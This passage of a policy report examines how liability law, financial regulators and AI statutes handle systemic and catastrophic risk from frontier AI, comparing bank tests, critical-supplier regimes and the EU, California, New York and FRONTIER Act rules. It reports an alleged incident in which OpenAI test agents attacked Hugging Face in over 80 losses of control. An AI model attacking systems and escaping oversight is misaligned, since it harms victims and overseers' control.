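The state can sue without showing that it suffered property damage, so it avoids the main obstacle that private victims face. The penalties it seeks are modest, at most $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Each defendant would pay up to $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or up to $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users.

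The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that a failed test earned any. A court order to change how OpenAI works would probably have more effect. Engadget expects such an order to require monitoring and secure testing environments (*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). A judge without a regulator's staff would be doing much of a regulator's job for a single company.

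The case may do little to establish strict liability. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a flawed testing environment and poor oversight, which implies that reasonable care would have prevented it.

### Money that comes too late

Liability cases can take decades to resolve. Lawsuits over Three Mile Island continued until 2003, 24 years after the accident. A public nuisance case by California cities and counties against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. By contrast, a shop that cannot pay its staff after an outage might close within weeks. Its suppliers would lose a customer and its bank might lose a loan, and a court award years later would not undo that damage.

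Insurers can pay victims quickly, as they did when they gave cash to evacuated families in Pennsylvania. But those families lived near one plant, and the insurers had agreed in advance to pay. The victims of a payment-system failure would be spread across the economy, and many would have no policy that covered it.

Businesses could insure their own income against AI and cyber failures, with the state sharing the largest losses as it does for terrorism. They could then claim without suing anybody, so the rule in *Robins* would not bar their claims. But this would give the developer no additional reason to prevent a failure. Nuclear and launch regulators still require licences and do not rely on insurance to make companies careful enough.

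## How financial regulators decide what is systemically important

Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators mainly ask whether a product will hurt people. Since the 2008 financial crisis, financial regulators have also asked how much damage a company's failure would do to the rest of the economy. They have written tests to answer this, first for banks and later for the technology companies that banks depend on.

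### Why checking one firm at a time was not enough

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. They assumed that if every bank was sound, the system was too. But banks can harm each other even when each acts prudently. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital, and wants to keep its capital at 5 per cent of assets. If it loses $1 billion, its remaining $4 billion of capital is enough for only $80 billion of assets, so it has to sell $19 billion of the $99 billion it has left. One bank can do this without much trouble, but if fifty banks sell the same kinds of assets in the same week, prices fall, every bank loses more money, and they all have to sell again.

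The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. A money market fund that held $785 million of its debt could no longer repay its investors in full, and frightened investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds, which many ordinary companies relied on for short-term loans. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurance company that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments. State regulators had mainly checked whether AIG's insurance subsidiaries could pay their policyholders, and nobody was responsible for assessing what would happen to the world's banks if AIG could not cover their losses.

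Economists call supervision of individual firms microprudential and supervision of the whole system macroprudential. Macroprudential supervisors need some way to decide which firms matter most to the system.

### The test for global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a scoring method in 2011 and has revised it since. The method has five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the score.

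| Category | What the regulators measure, with its weight |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet (20%) |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and the bank's own securities held by investors (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Payments handled and assets held for clients (6.67% each); securities issues underwritten and trading volume (3.33% each) |
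| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a clear market price, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners and debts to them (10% each) |

For each measure, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. The bank's score is the weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a per cent, and a bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank. A bank with 2 per cent of the total for size, 3 per cent for interconnectedness, 5 per cent for substitutability, 2 per cent for complexity and 3 per cent for cross-border activity would average 3 per cent and score 300. Supervisors can use their judgement to override the score in exceptional cases.

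The roughly 30 banks on the list must each hold extra capital equal to between 1 and 3.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with a score of 300 must hold an extra 1.5 per cent, which is $15 billion if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Listed banks must also issue debt that the authorities can turn into capital if the bank fails, prepare plans for closing down without public money, and accept closer supervision.

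Two cases in March 2023 exposed weaknesses in this approach. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, but its customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. The Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS, with public guarantees, instead of using the plan for winding it up. In the same month, Silicon Valley Bank failed. It was far too small for the list, and US rules exempted banks of its size from the strictest requirements. Yet within days US officials declared that closing it in the ordinary way would endanger the financial system, and they protected all its depositors. They feared that customers of similar banks would panic, a risk that none of the five categories measures directly.

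### The US test for companies that are not banks

After AIG, Congress wanted a way to supervise other large financial companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which then sets standards for it. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary. The Council must find that either the company's financial distress or features of its activities, such as their size, concentration or interconnectedness, could threaten US financial stability.

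In 2013 and 2014 the Council designated AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. None was still designated by the end of 2018. GE Capital sold most of its business, partly to escape the designation, so the threat of designation can itself make a company less important to the system. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the Council had not considered what designation would cost the company.

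Regulators have argued ever since about whether they must weigh costs. The Council adopted a cost-benefit requirement in 2019 and dropped it in 2023. Davis Polk (2023) explained that the Council did not consider the MetLife ruling binding on other courts. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a proposal approved in March, would restore the requirement. The Council would also have to estimate how likely a company is to get into financial distress, and could designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs.

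A small difference in the estimated chance of failure could decide whether a company is designated. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and federal supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $200 million a year. Supervision is worthwhile if the company would otherwise fail more often than once in 1,250 years. Officials would therefore designate the company if they expected one failure in 1,000 years but not if they expected one in 2,000, and no data could settle which estimate was right.

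The proposal would also raise the level of harm required. Under the 2023 framework, a threat to stability was something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The new definition would require a disruption to finance "sufficient to inflict severe damage on the broader U.S. economy". The Council would try to deal with risky activities across the industry before singling out a company, and would give that company a chance to fix the problem before designating it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes an official calling the new threshold "very high".

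The proposal has not settled the argument. Public comments closed in May, and the Council was still working on a final version in July, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The official account of its next meeting, in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), mentions votes on a budget and minutes but not on the guidance.

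Neither version would let the Council designate a frontier AI developer, however much damage the developer could do to banks. The law covers only companies that get at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities or have at least 85 per cent of their assets in them.

The industry-wide approach may suit AI better than designation would, even though the Council revived it to make regulation lighter. It first looks for products and practices that could be dangerous when many firms adopt them, and most banks using the same AI model would be such a practice. Under the proposal, the Council could notify the banks' regulators of the danger and ask them for a written response, but it could not make the developer do anything.

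### The EU and UK tests for banks' suppliers

Europe has gone further and regulates some technology companies directly because banks rely on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU financial authorities designate a supplier as critical. They consider four things:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given how many firms use it and how large they are
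- how important those firms are to the financial system
- whether the firms use the supplier for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

Unlike the bank test, this one has no category for the supplier's size, so a small company can be critical if enough large banks cannot operate without it.

Designation gives one of the three authorities the power to demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier then has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be $1 million a day, or about $180 million over six months. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier. A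 designated supplier from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within a year to keep its financial customers.

According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury usually acts on the regulators' advice, after consulting the supplier. Including "confidence" means the test also covers the kind of panic that the bank categories miss.

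A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, as the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. Regulators can investigate the supplier and make rules for it. But National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes that their oversight covers only the services it provides to the financial sector. Regulators could require a designated AI developer to have a backup data centre for its banking customers, but not stop it from releasing a model that hackers might misuse.

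The United States has no equivalent public list, although a 1962 law allows bank regulators to examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

### Designations so far

The EU published its first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, and Britain named its first four in July 2026. The British four were the European or UK arms of the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud businesses, all already on the EU list. Neither list included OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops frontier AI, but regulators designated its cloud business because so many banks run their systems on it.

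In November, Britain's Treasury designated five more suppliers as critical third parties, including the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had welcomed the first designations but said that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

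Many banks buy access to an AI model through a cloud company. If that company is on the list, regulators already have some influence over whether the service stays up. They have much less influence over whether the developer withdraws the model or changes how it behaves. The slow pace of designation is also a problem. Parliament passed the British law in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later. In that time, AI developers replaced their leading models more than once.

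### Applying the bank test to a frontier developer

A hypothetical frontier AI developer has $80 billion of assets and contracts to buy $300 billion of computing over the next several years. Sixty of the world's 100 largest banks use its models, and 20 of those banks use one to approve payments. Half of its customers are abroad.

The developer's size helps regulators judge the danger of its bankruptcy but is almost no help in judging the danger of an outage. By assets, the developer would be a medium-sized bank, since the largest global banks have trillions of dollars. Its computing contracts are more worrying, because cloud companies and their lenders are counting on that money. The Basel measure of size includes a bank's commitments as well as its assets, and regulators could include the developer's contracts in the same way when judging the effect of a bankruptcy. An outage would do the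 same harm to payments whatever the state of the developer's finances.

Interconnectedness applies to both dangers but needs two separate measures. Financial links are fairly easy to count from accounts and contracts, and they already worry regulators. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board drew attention in its August letter to cross-investment between AI companies and cloud providers. Operational links are harder to count. A survey by British regulators found third-party AI in 53 per cent of financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026), but that percentage does not show how many of the systems depend on the same model. Suppose a developer's customer list shows 20 banks, and another 15 buy fraud-detection software that runs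 on its model. If the model failed, all 35 would stop approving payments.

Substitutability is the closest fit, but regulators would have to measure it differently for an AI developer. They roughly estimate how hard a bank would be to replace from its share of payments and similar services. For a developer, they could measure this directly by asking how long each bank would need to switch to another model and whether that model's provider has enough spare computing capacity. If the developer handles 30 per cent of all business use and its rivals have spare capacity for only another 10 per cent, they could not take on two thirds of its customers' work. A bank's own tests would not reveal this shortage, because each bank can switch easily when no others are switching.

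The complexity criterion does not work for our developer. The Basel Committee counts derivatives and assets without a market price because they make a failed bank slow and difficult to wind up, and our developer has few of either. The complexity of the model is not a good substitute. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its answers, which makes the model hard to predict, but that is a different problem from closing the company. The main concern in a bankruptcy is whether somebody will pay to keep the model running while customers find another, and a regulator could ask the developer for a plan.

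Cross-border activity means something partly different for AI developers and needs a new measure. In banking, it reflects how hard it is for several countries to wind up one bank together. A financially sound AI developer may also have to cut off its foreign customers because its own government orders it to, as Anthropic did in June. Counting the critical services abroad that rely on the developer would be more useful than measuring its foreign debts.

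Even with better measures, the scoring formula would suit frontier AI poorly because it scores each firm relative to the rest of the sample. The average share among 75 banks is 1.33 per cent, so the 1.3 per cent threshold selects banks of roughly average importance or above. If there are only five frontier developers, their average share is 20 per cent. All five would probably pass the threshold, and would have done so just as easily before any bank used their models. Regulators would need an absolute measure, such as the share of payments that would stop if a model stopped working.

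None of the five categories covers misuse. A developer with no banking customers would score close to zero on substitutability, but criminals could still use its model to attack a hundred banks. The test is a reasonable basis for requiring important developers to have continuity plans and spare capacity, but not for deciding which models are safe to release.

### What the authorities asked for in 2026

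The risk that frontier AI would be misused alarmed financial authorities in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and finance officials met to discuss what it meant for banks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that month that it posed major cybersecurity risks. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority told British companies to plan for attacks that use such models, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

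The fullest official analysis is a formal warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), is dated 25 June. It defines frontier models by whether they can materially affect cyberattacks or defences, rather than by computing power or number of customers. It lists four areas in which banks and their regulators have become less resilient.

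The most concrete concern is how little time banks may have to fix software flaws. Software companies have usually had about 90 days to fix a newly found flaw before it became public, and human experts then needed days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack. Models can now do that in minutes or hours. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a longer note published with the warning, adds that a model can study a repair to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a bank needs five days to test a repair before installing it, and attackers need one day to work out the flaw. The bank can either remain exposed for four days or install the repair without proper tests and risk crashing its systems.

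The other three areas are:

- defenders' ability to test their systems and to detect and respond to attacks
- dependence on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud companies and widely used software
- the authorities' own ability to set expectations, run stress tests and prepare for a crisis

The ESRB also describes three imbalances that frontier models make worse, including one between countries and one between attackers and defenders. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, so European banks cannot count on access to the best models for their own defence. The ESRB expects attackers to benefit first from new models because they can use them at once, while a bank has to keep its services running, follow its own procedures and wait for its suppliers.

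The third imbalance is between large and small institutions. Much of the cost of cyber defence is the same whatever a bank's size. A $20 million programme would take 1 per cent of a bank's annual revenue if that revenue is $2 billion, but 20 per cent if it is $100 million. Since banks are connected, a successful attack on a small bank may affect others.

The ESRB wants operators of payment systems and exchanges to review their security, and supervisors to make sure they do. It also wants measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new frontier models. It lists AI providers among those who must cooperate but gives them no specific task. It has no authority over them, and its warnings are not binding even on public bodies. The note suggests that enforcing the EU's AI Act, which already applies to these models, could deal with some of the problems.

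The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can be more demanding. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter of 7 July, the chair of its supervisory board told bank chief executives to submit an action plan by 31 October (Buch, 2026). Each plan had to cover faster repairs, better detection of attacks and checks on suppliers, name the people responsible and provide enough money. Buch wrote that the main responsibility lies with banks' own management, and that banks remain fully accountable for risks from services they buy in. To make room for the work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months. It intends to compare all the plans for common weaknesses, which could reveal shared suppliers that no bank would notice alone.

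At the end of July the three EU financial authorities asked the wider industry to take similar steps and began asking designated suppliers how they handle the risks from frontier models (A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026)). The authorities will use the answers to plan future oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*. This is the clearest case of financial authorities using powers over suppliers in response to frontier AI, but those suppliers are mostly cloud, data and telecommunications companies.

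In August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board. He asked governments to make the safe release and deployment of models a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their main suppliers could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). He also said firms and technology providers should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. Seers reports for Reuters that Bailey thinks many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November he called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new models before and after release.

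Most of the specific duties in these statements fall on banks. The simplest explanation is that financial regulators have the legal power to give orders to banks but not to AI developers. Placing the duties on banks also makes sense because criminals may use a foreign model or one that anybody can download, so banks need stronger defences whatever rules apply to domestic developers.

But banks cannot do everything themselves. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in widely used software and has it repaired before releasing its model, thousands of banks benefit. Otherwise, each bank would have to find and deal with the flaw on its own. The appeals for safe release reflect this, but they are requests to governments, and none specifies which tests a model should pass.

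### The limits of official judgement

These statements rank dangers but rarely estimate how likely they are. CMS's *ESRB* reports that in June the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe". The change shows that the board's members were more worried than in March, but not whether they thought the chance of a systemic cyberattack in the next year was 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Bailey's phrase "most immediate concern" also conveys urgency without estimating likelihood.

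The ESRB's note describes three imaginary crises "without any implied likelihood". In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. Some crypto firms go bankrupt and one bank fails, but the wider financial system keeps working. Under this report's definition, this crisis would not be systemic. The ESRB also acknowledges that there is little data on how frontier models perform in real attacks.

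Regulators have trouble collecting the information they need to decide what is systemically important. EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that it may miss suppliers further down the chain and that some firms are exempt. Banks often do not know everywhere they use AI. Surveys suggest that authorities are slower to adopt AI than the firms they oversee and have little data on the harm it does. If so, the absence of reported damage is weak evidence that AI is safe.

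In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among more investors. Two years later those investors' losses were central to the financial crisis. Having missed that danger, officials now have reason to err in the other direction, because they are likely to be blamed more for ignoring a disaster than for issuing a warning that came to nothing. The proposal to make the US Council estimate probabilities is partly a response to this incentive, though it could also prevent action against dangers too new to have a record.

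Ranking can still be useful without a precise probability. The Basel score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the failure is. The Federal Reserve has used this kind of score to decide how much extra capital a bank needs. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, it should be one-fifth as likely, so that the expected damage is the same. Regulators can estimate how much capital this takes because they have decades of data on banks' losses. They have no such data for AI, so even if they knew that one developer's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, they could not say how much testing or spare capacity would make it one-fifth as likely.

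## What AI laws and bills count as systemic or catastrophic risk

Financial regulators can give orders to banks and some of their suppliers, while AI-specific laws apply to the developers themselves. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The most detailed proposal in the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. European lawmakers adopted the banking term "systemic risk", while American lawmakers use "catastrophic risk". Neither term covers quite the same dangers as systemic economic risk.

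### Which models and companies the laws cover

Lawmakers have mostly started from the computing power used in training, which they count in operations such as single additions or multiplications.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training operations | Companies with the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the European Commission | Any size |
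| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | More than 10²⁶ | Three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws, but the main difference, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, is that it requires independent audits. The audits begin in 2028.

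The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The Commission must consider the criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is the closest any threshold in these laws comes to measuring economic dependence.

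Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory with $20 billion in AI spending but $40 million in revenue would have only the basic duties.

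The bill's sponsors addressed one of Ball's objections, that older thresholds overlooked the later stages of training that produced reasoning models, by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards total computation. But officials could only raise the threshold, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation. The EU has more room to respond because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can adjust its threshold or add new ones.

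### What harm counts

The EU definition of systemic risk sets three conditions and no numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 51*. The last condition fits a failure that passes from a developer to software companies, then to banks and their customers.

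The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and most leading developers have signed, narrows the definition's focus. Signatories must always assess four dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure and to economic security. A developer could therefore treat dependence on its model as a systemic risk, but it has much more discretion over that than over the four named dangers.

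The American definitions are far more precise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
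- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

California's definition is nearly identical, except that its list of weapons omits cyber weapons. Both definitions cover intangible property, so destroyed data might count, but a fall in share prices does not.

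New York legislators first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase that a court might have applied to some purely financial losses. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of the text with wording close to California's, and they later removed both provisions.

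An incident can count as a catastrophe in law without being systemic, because a loss of $1 billion is tiny for a whole economy. The US produces that much in about 20 minutes, and its weather agency counted 27 storms, droughts and other disasters of at least that size in 2024.

### What developers must do

EU law requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers that follow the code of practice have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act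 doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market.

California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own use of their models. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to California within 15 days, while New York will allow 72 hours. New York is also placing its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Officials there will have an unusual chance to compare what they learn from developers with what they know about the banks that use the models, although the law does not require them to check whether many banks depend on the same models.

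The FRONTIER Act combines most of these duties and also covers internal use. A frontier developer would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control, each of which might have required a report.

The bill's main innovation is its system of private inspectors. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", which would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. Each very large developer would hire one and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the inspector would tell the developer and the government whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations, and the inspector would have another seven days to judge the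 response.

Officials would thus license the inspectors but not the models, and developers could release a model without an inspector's approval. Under the bill, developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation if they refuse access or fail to respond, but not if they respond and decline to make a recommended change. Later regulations could make some changes compulsory.

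An inspector that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires officials to revoke an inspector's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill also weakens the pressure on inspectors to be strict by protecting them from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, an inspector could be sued only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so businesses that lost money would have no claim against it.

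### Weighing benefits against risks

The inspectors would accept precautions that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. None of the older industries uses quite the same standard.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $20 billion, so it meets the standard. A further $1 billion precaution would halve the chance of catastrophe, preventing $10 billion of expected harm. Under Shavell's theory the developer should take this precaution, but the standard does not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The standard therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more risk in place. US nuclear law is stricter because it requires adequate protection regardless of cost.

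The bill also leaves "anticipated benefits" undefined, so they could include all the extra income that businesses earn by using the model, while catastrophic risk includes only casualties and property damage from the listed kinds of incident. A model might bring businesses $30 billion but have a 2 per cent chance of an accidental outage that costs them $3 trillion in income. The expected loss would be $60 billion, twice the benefit, but on a literal reading it would not count, and the model would pass the comparison.

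### Who can stop a model

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The order expressly creates no authority for licensing, advance clearance or permits (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

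Ten days later, the same government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A state can evidently take a model off the market without a licensing system, but developers and their customers are then less able to predict when it will act or what it will require.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer used only internally, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could mean up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on this ground outside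 this process.

This procedure would protect developers better than the one Anthropic faced in June, but mainly after the first few weeks. Until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, so a provisional order could have caused the same interruption without a formal finding or ordinary court review. The secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, for example to let hospitals and banks keep using a model while they looked for a replacement. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to consider how a shutdown would affect them.

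The European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. State officials cannot do so under the California or New York law. Two other bills in Congress would go further than either:

- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, is the closest to licensing. The National Security Agency would examine covered models for cyber and weapons dangers, normally for 30 days with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The US drug law of 1938 worked in much the same way.
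- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

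### Three economic failures the definitions miss

Under the American texts, the faulty update in the earlier example would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident. Payments stopped at 40 banks for three days and the economy lost $4.7 billion, but there was no attack or anything resembling a crime, and the model stayed under control. The only clear property damage was $10 million of spoiled food.

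The result might be the same even if an AI agent had caused the outage through a cyberattack. The conduct would then qualify, but the property damage or loss would still have to exceed $1 billion. A customer who cannot use a bank deposit for three days still owns it, and a shop's lost sales may not count as lost property.

The EU definition fits this case better, because the failure spread along a supply chain from one widely used model. The reporting rule may miss part of the damage, because a three-day payment outage may not count as an "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer might therefore have to report the spoiled food, as serious harm to property, but not the outage.

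A slow loss of confidence is even harder to fit into these legal definitions. Over six months, companies could find that several leading models make costly mistakes in accounting, and cancel their contracts. AI shares could then lose $3 trillion, investors could stop refinancing data centres, and weakened banks could lend less to everyone. This scenario involves no single incident and none of the conduct on the American list, and its largest loss is in share values, which lawmakers have excluded.

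Excluding share-price losses is reasonable because if a developer is worth $1 trillion, a fall of just over 0.1 per cent in its share price destroys more than $1 billion, and a rival's better product could cause that on any day. But in this example the wider economy is harmed by the fall in lending, which is not property damage either. The EU definition might cover it as harm to society as a whole, though a developer could reply that the risk of unreliable accounting is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities.

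A developer's insolvency falls outside all these definitions because no model causes the losses. If the company cannot pay for its computing contracts, its lenders and suppliers may lose far more than $1 billion, and many of those losses would not be losses of equity. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers that are not publicly traded to name anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them, but it would not require them to disclose their debts or plan how to keep their models running in a bankruptcy.

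Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to tax "systemically important" AI companies comes closer to the language of bank regulation. A tax would reduce the danger only if a company could lower what it owes by becoming less important to the system, as GE Capital shrank partly to escape supervision. The tax would not by itself give customers an alternative supplier.

### Choosing what to measure

Computing power is a convenient way to decide which models to test for misuse, because officials can check it without understanding what a model does. But it can select the wrong model when the concern is dependence on a model. Suppose one model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has no customers, while another took 3 × 10²⁵ and approves payments at 40 banks. American law would cover only the first. The EU threshold would cover both, but only because it is lower.

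The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers a system if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger models, while a fixed computing threshold covers models that cost less to train. If $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations today and prices halve every two years, training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations will cost only $50 million in four years. That model would fall below the cost threshold but above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators should prefer the computing threshold if they worry more about missing dangerous models, and the cost threshold if they worry more about burdening small companies.

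Revenue thresholds spare small companies compliance costs and make rules less likely to entrench the largest developers. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people use a product. But the companies these thresholds exempt are often the least able to pay for a disaster, and revenue is a crude measure of how much others depend on a company. A company that earns $10 billion from entertainment matters less to the payment system than one that earns $400 million from banks, but only the first exceeds a $500 million threshold.

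A capability threshold would be the most direct way to find models that criminals could misuse. The EU AI Act allows for one by letting regulators classify a model as a systemic risk based on tests of its capabilities. But officials learn whether a model meets the threshold only after it is trained, and the result depends on how good the tests are.

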